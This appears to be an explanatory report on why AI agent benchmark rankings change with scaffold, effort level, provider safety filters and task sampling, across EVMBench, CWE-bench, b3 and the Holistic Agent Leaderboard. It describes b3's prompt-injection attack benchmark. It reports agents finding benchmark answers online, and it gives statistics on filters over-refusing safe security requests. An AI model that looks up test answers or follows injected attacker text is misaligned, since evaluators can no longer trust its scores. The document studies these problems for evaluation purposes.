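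OpenAI's page now lists 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, and gives GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 71.0% on Exploit instead of 72.2%, without explaining the changes. EVMBench's developers don't appear to have replied publicly to the re-evaluation, and The Block's report quotes no response from them.

EVMBench also doesn't penalize findings that match no known vulnerability, so an agent can only gain by reporting everything suspicious. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* measured the share of each agent's findings that matched a known vulnerability. Without skills, it was 28.8% for GPT-5.5, 27.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 20.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for GLM-5.1. This measure puts Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead of Opus 4.8, even though Opus found 15 more of the known vulnerabilities, because Opus reported 308 findings and Gemini reported 170. Some of the unmatched findings may be real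 flaws that the human auditors missed, and OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell.

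## SWE-Test, CWE-bench and b3: rankings on other security tests

On EVMBench, rankings changed most clearly between types of task, and many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. Three other security benchmarks test different skills: reaching rarely used code in a program, repairing flawed software, and resisting attacks. Their results also show how a provider's safety filter can affect a ranking.

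### Feedback, scaffold and effort in SWE-Test

Finding a flaw often means finding an input that makes a program run neglected code. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with tasks that an agent clearly passes or fails. Each task names a branch, a point where the program takes one of two paths depending on a condition, and the agent must write an input that makes the program take the unused path. The 60 tasks come from 16 real C and C++ programs, and all are solvable because automated testing had already found a working input for each.

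In Open-loop mode, the agent has only the source code. In Feedback-enabled mode, it can also check how close an input came to the target. Both modes allow 24 hours per task. The table gives pass rates for the seven models that ran in Claude Code, five of which also ran in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold.

| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
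| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

Feedback raised the average in Claude Code from 19.3% to 36.4%, but the same models came first, second and last. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without feedback, calculated from these scores, is 0.67. In a third mode, with no fixed target and 12 hours per program, a preview version of Qwen3.8-Max again came first of five models, with seven confirmed bugs to the runner-up's five.

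The scaffold had a larger effect. With feedback, the five models that ran in both scaffolds averaged 33% in Claude Code and 7% in Terminus 2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14 points lower in Terminus 2 and GLM-5.2 scored 32 points lower, so DeepSeek overtook GLM-5.2. Tau between the two rankings is 0.5. Seven of the ten model pairs are in the same order, two are reversed and one is tied in Claude Code.

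The general drop is too large to be chance, but the swap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek could be, because each configuration had only one trial per task. GLM-5.2 led in Claude Code by four tasks, or 7 points, with a standard error of about 9. DeepSeek led in Terminus 2 by 11 points, with a standard error of at least 7. Shi and colleagues also left trials that produced no score out of the pass rates. They count one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2, so its 3.7% pass rate implies that only about 27 of the 60 tasks had scores. Pass rates based on different sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable.

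Two of the models were also tested in their own developers' scaffolds. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder. Both did better there than in Terminus 2, but each scored less than half what it did in Claude Code, a competitor's product. Evaluators can't assume a model does best in its own developer's scaffold.

Shi and colleagues varied reasoning effort for one model, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. With feedback, it scored 25.0% at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it scored 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. GLM-5.1 came last of seven in the main comparison, which used each model's default effort. Its high-effort score would have put it third, but the other six might have gained as much from a higher setting.

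### Different leaders on public and held-out tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built *CWE-bench* by planting new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The benchmark covers 185 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. An agent receives the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but no hint about what is wrong or where. A repair passes if it blocks a set of prepared exploits and the software still works.

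Of the 250 tasks, 100 are public and the developers keep the other 150 private. Eleven models attempted every task four times at high reasoning effort, with an hour per attempt. Each model ran in only one scaffold, so the results can't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's.

| Model | All tasks | Public | Held-out | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
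| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 79.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 67.8% | 63.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 55.5% | 54.2% | 71.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 52.0% | 44.2% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | 46.2% | 45.2% | 60.4% |
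| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | 45.0% | 45.7% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 41.5% | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 63.6% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks, 0.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5. On the held-out tasks it falls to fourth, 3.8 points behind Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder, which tie for first. The standard error of each leader's score is roughly 4 points on the public set and a little over 3 on the held-out set. Gemini therefore lost 4.4 points relative to Opus 5.5 between the sets, with a standard error of about 7 if the two models' scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models task by task would reduce that error, but probably not enough to make the change statistically significant, because the leading models solve noticeably different tasks.

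The change of leader is therefore not evidence that Gemini had seen the public tasks. The benchmark was also new, as Collinear AI (2026), the company behind it, launched a 100-task version only in September. The two sets are best treated as samples of similar tasks.

Tau between the public and held-out orders is 0.62, with 44 of 55 pairs in the same order, ten reversed and one tied. All ten reversals are within the top four or within the bottom five. The benchmark reliably separates the top four from the bottom five, with DeepSeek and Grok between them, but it can't order the models within either group. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results, and its intervals for the top four overlap.

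The ranking also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. GPT-6 Astra is fourth on average pass rate but solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other model. It had few tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others, so extra attempts helped it little, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves ahead of it when one success in four attempts is enough. A team that will run an agent once might reasonably choose a different model from a team that can check several attempts.

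The leader also changes across the benchmark's ten classes of weakness. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three of them outright. But each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so standard errors are about 6 to 10 points and much of this variation could be chance.

### When a safety filter decides the score

On CWE-bench, an attempt counts as a failure if the provider's safety filter blocks the request, so the ranking can reflect filtering policy as well as skill. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report how often requests were blocked. Each of the four leading models passed at least 64% of its attempts, so at most 36% were blocked. But their scores are within 3 points of each other, so a small difference in how often they were blocked could have decided their order.

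Other security benchmarks do report refusals. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on 39 hacking-competition challenges from Cybench. The last column below is a separate calculation that excludes refused attempts.

| Model | Refused, of 117 attempts | Solved, refusals as failures | Solved, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
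| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 attempts that went ahead. Kassianik and colleagues reran the GPT-5.6 models after their account passed an OpenAI verification check. Sol rose to 87.2% and Terra to 85.5%, while Luna fell to 72.6%, reversing the order of the three. The researchers caution that the date and the provider's systems had also changed, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

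*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, leaves refusals out of its pass rates, but this doesn't solve the problem because the requests that get past a filter may be easier than the ones it stops. With refusals left out, Sol's 100% is based on 11 attempts, and Fable 5 has no score. Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer with that account would get, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring the model's skill, though on a selected set of tasks.

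The filters are usually separate from the model. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,290 security requests, some classed as safe and others as risky. Provider filters, including those that hand a request to another model, produced 99.5% of the refusals from the seven closed models. Five of the seven refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models refused 15 requests in total.

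As a result, the open-weight models ranked first, completing 62% to 68% of safe requests correctly. Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of safe requests, the lowest share of any model. Of the safe requests it accepted and the researchers could check, it completed 78.1% successfully, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8.

Access can also differ within one leaderboard. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which counts refusals as failures, lists Opus 5.5 twice among 48 entries: 40th with 55.4%, and 9th with 74.6% in a run labelled "CVP". Vals AI doesn't explain the label there, but it probably marks different access rather than a different model. GPT-6 Sol is second with 78.0%, while GPT-6 Astra is 45th with 41.1%. About half of CyberBench's tasks ask for an input that triggers a flaw, and Saebo and colleagues found that Astra's provider blocked all such requests. If the provider also blocked them on CyberBench,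 Astra could not have scored much above 48%, however skilled it was.

Refusal rates also vary with the wording of a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that three models refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of requests from a legitimate defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", against 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but no such words.

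### How b3's developers tested their own ranking

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 34 models resist attacks when running inside an agent. Its benchmark, b3, freezes an agent at a single step, such as just after a travel assistant has read some web pages, and adds an attacker's text to the model's input. A lower score means fewer attacks succeeded. The benchmark has ten scenarios, each with three levels of defence, and uses 210 attacks chosen from 194,331 that players of an online game had submitted against seven models.

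A provider's filter could raise a model's rank on b3, but it can only lower it on CWE-bench. Bazinska and colleagues tested the open-weight models without extra safeguards, and note that closed models typically come with them.

The researchers then checked how much the ranking depended on their choice of attacks. The order stayed the same when they never scored a model on attacks first made against it. Most of the order also held when they used three times as many attacks, or an equal number first made against each of the seven targeted models. Removing the strongest attacks changed the order more.

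They also replaced the average over all attacks with the single most successful attack in each scenario. The main text reports that this didn't change the ranking, but the appendix says only that the ranking doesn't depend strongly on the choice, so a few models may have moved.

To test whether the choice of scenarios affects the ranking, Bazinska and colleagues wrote ten new ones and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The old and new rankings had a Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, of 0.75. They then had the attacks adapted back to the original scenarios, and the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.57, even though the scenarios were the same. They concluded that attack quality matters more than the choice of scenarios.

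That conclusion is plausible, but the checks may have covered few models. According to the appendix, the correlations of 0.75 and 0.57 are higher than about 97% and 90%, respectively, of those from random rankings. Those percentages are consistent with a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, a correlation of 0.57 would be higher than nearly all of those from random rankings. If the checks covered only the seven models that players had attacked, they give little assurance about the other 27.

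Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model at all three levels of defence, but the best and worst models changed with the type of attack. Turning reasoning on made most models more secure, but it made two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, less secure.

Model rankings changed with attack quality and type in b3 and with how repeated attempts were counted in CWE-bench. They mostly held when SWE-Test added feedback and when b3 changed its averaging. A new sample of tasks in CWE-bench reordered only models with similar scores. Rankings also changed when SWE-Test switched scaffolds, but confirming that effect would take more than one trial per task.

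## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: nine benchmarks, several scaffolds, two effort levels

Most models ran in only one scaffold on the security benchmarks, so it was hard to tell how much of a score came from the model and how much from the scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, compares the two contributions on several benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Earlier researchers had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

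| Benchmark | Tasks run | What the agent does | Scaffolds in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | Carries out tasks on live websites | SeeAct, Browser-Use |
| AssistantBench | 33 | Researches practical questions on the web | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | 165 | Answers questions that need search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | Reproduces the results of scientific papers from their code | CORE-Agent, generalist |
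| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | Analyses scientific data | Self-Debug |
| SciCode | 65 | Programs scientific algorithms | Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | Fixes reported faults in software | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| USACO | 307 | Solves problems from a programming contest | Episodic + Semantic |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | Handles requests from airline customers | Generalist |

Three of the nine models ran at two effort levels, which gives twelve combinations of model and effort on most benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues built the generalist scaffold, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark. The other scaffolds are specialists from earlier work.

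### Separating the scaffold from the benchmark

Many agent benchmarks come with their own code for running agents, and connecting a new scaffold to one could take a week of work. HAL puts a layer of software between the benchmark and the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues call this layer a harness, but it runs scaffolds rather than being one.

The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need and the scoring code. The scaffold only has to supply one function that takes a task and returns an answer. For each task, the harness sets up a fresh environment, often a rented virtual machine, and copies in the task files and the scaffold. It then starts the scaffold, records every call to the model, passes the answer to the benchmark's scoring code and deletes the machine. A translation library converts requests into each provider's format, so an evaluator can change the model, the scaffold or the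 benchmark without rewriting the other two.

The separation isn't perfect, because some benchmarks put instructions to the agent inside the tasks. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and to return a blank if they can't find the answer. The Browser-Use scaffold tells them to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Models that tried to follow both instructions sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark graded as wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 also declined to answer some questions after finding the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. Conflicting instructions like these lower the scores of cautious models more than those of models that guess.

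### Different leaders on different benchmarks

OpenAI's o3 came first on AssistantBench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench, and GPT-5 came first on GAIA, Online Mind2Web and USACO. Opus 4.1 led CORE-Bench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led TAU-bench, and four configurations tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified Mini.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the model rankings on eight of the benchmarks using Spearman's correlation. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.46. Agreement was strongest between SciCode and ScienceAgentBench, at 0.80, and weakest between AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.07. SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO both test programming, yet their correlation was only 0.09.

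The scaffold usually changed with the benchmark, so these figures do not isolate the effect of task type. Small samples also pull correlations towards zero. AssistantBench had 33 tasks, and the best configuration on SciCode solved six of 65 problems.

### Specialist scaffolds against a generalist

On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialist scaffold beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons that used the same model and effort level. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it won 11 of 12. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

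On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the four Claude configurations scored 8 to 30 points lower with the generalist than with SWE-Agent, while the five OpenAI configurations scored 34 to 48 points lower. With SWE-Agent, o4-mini at low effort tied Opus 4.1 for first place at 54%. With the generalist, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and o4-mini scored 6%. This 36-point gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with one run each. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.38.

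The strangest result is that o3 solved 23 of 50 tasks with SWE-Agent and none with the generalist, although its generalist run cost $586, more than any other on that benchmark. Because o3 is a capable model, its total failure looks more like an incompatibility than a lack of skill. Kapoor and colleagues don't explain it, but they describe similar problems. For example, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it withdrew a setting that many scaffolds relied on. The team fixed the faults it found, but some may have remained.

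On CORE-Bench Hard the order was more stable, with a tau of 0.55. When the generalist replaced CORE-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort took first place from Opus 4.1 by only one task.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that specialist scaffolds consistently do better. In their appendix, the specialist won all seven comparisons on ScienceAgentBench, but the generalist won six of nine on GAIA. The main results leave these runs out because the team hadn't tested every model with the generalist there.

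### SeeAct and Browser-Use

Online Mind2Web gives the clearest view of a change in order, because it has 300 tasks and two specialist scaffolds. SeeAct works mainly from screenshots of web pages, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library. Ten combinations of model and effort ran in both:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 42.3% | 32.0% | −10.3 |
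| o3, medium | 39.0% | 29.0% | −10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7% | 39.3% | +2.7 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0% | 20.0% | −12.0 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7% | 18.3% | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | +6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3% | 39.3% | +9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | +2.3 |

GPT-5 and o3 lead with SeeAct. With Browser-Use, Claude models take the top four places and GPT-5 drops to sixth of these ten models. Tau between the two columns is 0.07, with 22 pairs in the same order, 19 reversed and 4 tied in at least one column. An evaluator who knows the order under one scaffold can therefore infer almost nothing about the order under the other.

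Kapoor and colleagues summarise that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. But GPT-4.1 gained 6 points with Browser-Use. It is the only OpenAI model here that doesn't reason before answering, so only OpenAI's reasoning models seem to do worse with Browser-Use.

Each configuration ran only once, and the websites were live, so pages may have changed between runs. Still, each of these differences has a standard error of only about 4 points, and all four OpenAI reasoning configurations lost at least 10 points. The gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 shifted by almost 14 points, about 2.5 times its standard error. The evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model's developer is much stronger than the evidence for any model's exact rank.

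The scaffolds also differed in cost. The best run, GPT-5 in SeeAct, cost $171. The runner-up, Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, scored 2 points lower and cost $1,577, about nine times as much. Part of the cost difference comes from the scaffold, since Sonnet 4 cost $246 in SeeAct.

The ratio of nine is now in doubt. According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, a logging fault doubled the reported costs and token counts for some models but not others, and the team hasn't yet recalculated them. The true ratio is below five if the fault affected only Sonnet 4's run, or about eighteen if it affected only GPT-5's.

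### What the effort comparison found

Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons in which only the effort level changed. In the paper's score tables, accuracy was lower at the higher effort level in 17 comparisons, equal in 4 and higher in 15. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but there is a majority (21 of 36) only if the ties are counted as declines.

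The average change, calculated from the same tables, is a gain of 0.4 points, and only five of the 36 changes were larger than 10 points. Most cells had a single run because repeating the more expensive benchmarks would have cost too much. On 50 tasks, a difference of several points is weak evidence of a real difference. These results are not evidence that more reasoning generally harms or helps agents.

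The two effort levels also meant different things for different models. For the Claude models, the lower level meant no reasoning and "high" meant an allowance of 4,096 reasoning tokens, a small fraction of the 128,000 tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can produce in one response. For o4-mini, the team compared OpenAI's low and high settings, whose token budgets OpenAI doesn't disclose. Higher effort raised o4-mini's score by 4 points on average and lowered the Claude models' scores by about 1.4. Neither figure is strong evidence about later models, which can reason for far longer.

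A few of the changes were large enough to alter the rankings. On TAU-bench, all three models did worse at higher effort, and Opus 4.1 fell from 54% (second among the 14 configurations in the table) to 32% (sixth). On USACO, o4-mini rose from 30.9% (ninth) to 58.0% (second). USACO has 307 problems, so a 27-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

But Princeton University's *HAL* now lists those two USACO configurations at 53.1% for low effort and 64.8% for high effort. The gain from higher effort has shrunk to 12 points, mostly because the low-effort score rose so much. There is no reason for the revision on the front page, but whatever the cause, the largest effort effect in the paper depended partly on something other than effort.

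### Ranking by accuracy, dollars or tokens

An evaluator who cares about cost can look for configurations on the Pareto frontier, which are those for which no alternative is at least as accurate for less money. Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures as alternatives. For instance, sending 30% of tasks to agent A and 70% to agent B gives a cost and an accuracy between those of the two agents.

The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On AssistantBench, Opus 4.1 at high effort cost $780 and scored 13.8%, while o3 cost $15 and scored 38.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, more than any other model, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were each on it for four. Gemini never had the highest accuracy, but it was cheap enough to reach the frontier with a low score. A count of frontier places is therefore a poor guide for anyone who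 needs high accuracy.

On USACO, the choice of measure can change the leader. The last two columns below are calculated from the published totals. "Output tokens" includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per solved problem | Output tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 69.7% | $64 | $0.30 | 24,000 |
| o4-mini, high | 58.0% | $44 | $0.25 | 41,000 |
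| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 51.5% | $268 | $1.69 | 7,500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | $28 | $0.20 | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.1% | $12 | $0.10 | 12,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | $1.46 | $0.02 | 13,000 |

GPT-5 is the most accurate, Gemini costs the least and Opus 4.1 uses the fewest tokens. Opus 4.1 produced few output tokens, but they cost $75 per million, compared with $0.40 for Gemini's. If the fault that doubled some figures on Online Mind2Web also affected USACO, Gemini would still be the cheapest, but Opus 4.1 might no longer use the fewest tokens.

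Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier on one of eight benchmarks and on the token frontier on three. Prices can change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so a ranking by dollars may go out of date even if the models and their answers don't change. A ranking by tokens avoids that problem but doesn't show what the work will cost.

### Test answers in the TAU-bench scaffold

HAL keeps a full log of each rollout. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs with Docent, which uses a language model to flag behaviour matching a written description. They checked samples of the flags by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark.

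The search exposed a fault in the "few-shot" scaffold from TAU-bench's official code repository. This scaffold shows the model worked examples before each task, and its file of examples contained tasks from the test. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it. They discarded all of the results because they couldn't tell from the final scores alone how much the examples had helped each model.

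That left the generalist as the only scaffold for TAU-bench in the paper, and the ranking depended heavily on it. With the generalist, o4-mini at high effort scored 18%. The leaderboard has since added another scaffold, TAU-bench Tool Calling, with which o4-mini at high effort scores 56%. This matches the highest score with the generalist, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved. The 38-point difference between o4-mini's two scores is more than four standard errors.

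The logs also contained eight cases of agents finding a benchmark's answers online, though in some of these the agent ignored them. On AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. If one model runs into such obstacles more often than another, the ranking can change even when the two are equally skilled.

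The companies hosting the models caused some of the faults. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, the service used in the EVMBench re-evaluation, could by default send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions. This gives a specific reason for the researchers' worry about OpenRouter.

### How a new scaffold solved CORE-Bench

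In late November 2025, the HAL team tested Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. With CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialist scaffold, the model scored 42%, less than the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the benchmark with Claude Code and sent the team the results. On 3 December the team published a statement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Opus 4.5 had scored 78% with Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected the grading.

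Four models have scores in both scaffolds on the leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard*. These are their runs at the default effort setting:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% |

When the scaffold changes from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, Opus 4.1 falls from first to last, and the other three models keep their order. Opus 4.1 solves four fewer of the 45 tasks, which could be chance, and so could its lead over Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5's 36-point lead over Opus 4.1 with Claude Code is nearly four standard errors. The safest reading is that CORE-Agent hid a large difference between the two models, and perhaps didn't truly reverse it.

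The HAL team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4, from an earlier series, also gained 18 points, so tuning of the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation unless that gain was luck. On SWE-Test, models from other developers also did far better in Claude Code than in a general-purpose scaffold. Nobody has reported CORE-Bench results for other developers' models in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the scaffold favours Anthropic's models or simply suits the benchmark.

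Separate problems with the grading and the tasks led to the correction from 78% to 95%. To allow for small variations in a paper's results, the benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks had ambiguous questions. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online.

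Few people noticed these faults when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. The faults lower strong agents' scores most, because weak agents fail before rounding matters. The team reported the manual correction only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so 78% is the fair figure to compare with other models' scores.

The HAL team designed the leaderboard on the assumption that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so that one scaffold could be used to compare many models. The statement presents the CORE-Bench result as a sign that this assumption may no longer hold. The team's Online Mind2Web results from September 2025 had already provided strong evidence against it. The team said it would look for scaffolds that suit particular models, and urged AI companies to name the scaffold whenever they publish a score.

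### Where the leaderboard stands now

The leaderboard has grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has stopped adding new models and now focuses on measuring how reliably agents behave. The latest models in its CORE-Bench table, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from November 2025. HAL therefore records how scaffolds and effort affected an earlier generation of models, but it can no longer be used to identify the best model.

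Some of these results have changed since the paper. Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent now scores 68% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, up from 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort leads with 72%. On GAIA, the top three entries all use the generalist scaffold, with Sonnet 4.5 first at 74.5%.

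## Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold? Conflicting analyses of shared data

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes each configuration's result on every task. Two papers from 2026 reanalysed these results and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) reported that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, with Spearman correlations of about 0.9, but that predictions of the scores themselves become unreliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agreement between scaffolds ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, which is close to none, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

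Both results can be right, because Ndzomga didn't compare the same models in two scaffolds.

### Ranking agents on fewer tasks

Ndzomga, a co-author of the original HAL paper, proposed making agent evaluations cheaper by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. An agent here means one model in one scaffold, and tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to separate them. Ndzomga applied the rule to data from seven HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks but failed on SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the range.

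In a leave-one-scaffold-out test, Ndzomga set aside every agent that ran in one scaffold and chose the tasks using the other agents' pass rates. Ndzomga then ranked the held-out agents by their scores on the chosen tasks and again by their scores on the full benchmark. With the 30–70% rule, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.93 across the six benchmarks that allowed the test.

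Both of an agent's scores therefore come from the same scaffold. They also share data, because the chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark (15 of 45 tasks on CORE-Bench Hard, 95 of 300 on Online Mind2Web), which guarantees some agreement. Even random subsets of similar size averaged 0.78 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.81 on Online Mind2Web across all of Ndzomga's tests.

An invented example shows how a perfect result on this test can go with a complete reversal between scaffolds:

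| Model | Scaffold 1, chosen tasks | Scaffold 1, all tasks | Scaffold 2, chosen tasks | Scaffold 2, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 60 | 41 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| C | 41 | 40 | 61 | 60 |

Within each scaffold, the chosen tasks give the same model ranking as the full set, so leave-one-scaffold-out would give a correlation of 1, even though A is the best model in scaffold 1 and the worst in scaffold 2.

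Ndzomga claims more in the appendix than the leave-one-scaffold-out test can support. The appendix sets out a theory in which scores from old scaffolds predict the order of full scores in a new one, and Ndzomga says there that the test measures this relationship directly. But according to the methods section, each prediction uses the held-out agent's own scores in the new scaffold, and the old scaffolds only help to choose the tasks.

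Ndzomga also argues in the appendix that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, while acknowledging that some scaffolds suit particular model families. This is plausible, but many models on a leaderboard are close enough in ability to swap places when the scaffold changes, as they did on Online Mind2Web.

### Splitting a score into its sources

Hardy and colleagues directly addressed the change of scaffold. They estimated reliability with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour.

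Their HAL data contain 29,923 rollouts, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. Each rollout is a pass or a fail. For each benchmark, they modelled the log-odds of a pass, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. The model adds up an overall average and six adjustments:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold

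Each adjustment varies around zero, and its variance (the square of its typical size) is written σ² with a letter for its source: I for task ("item"), M for model and A for scaffold ("agent").

| Variance | What it describes | Can it reorder models tested on the same tasks in the same scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_M | Some models are better overall | It is the difference the ranking should show |
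| σ²_I | Some tasks are harder | No |
| σ²_A | Some scaffolds are better overall | No |
| σ²_IA | Some tasks are easier in certain scaffolds | No |
| σ²_IM | Some models do better on certain tasks | Yes |
| σ²_MA | Some models do better in certain scaffolds | Yes |
| σ²_e | Everything else, including luck | Yes |

The last variance is fixed at π²/3 (about 3.29), the standard value for statistical models of this kind. Because HAL rarely repeats a rollout, this term combines random variation between runs with any effect specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold.

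For a test with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

R_model = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i × n_a))

The numerator is the variance from consistent differences between models, and the denominator adds the variance from everything else that could change their order. Adding tasks shrinks the σ²_IM and σ²_e terms but not the σ²_MA term, which shrinks only when scaffolds are added.

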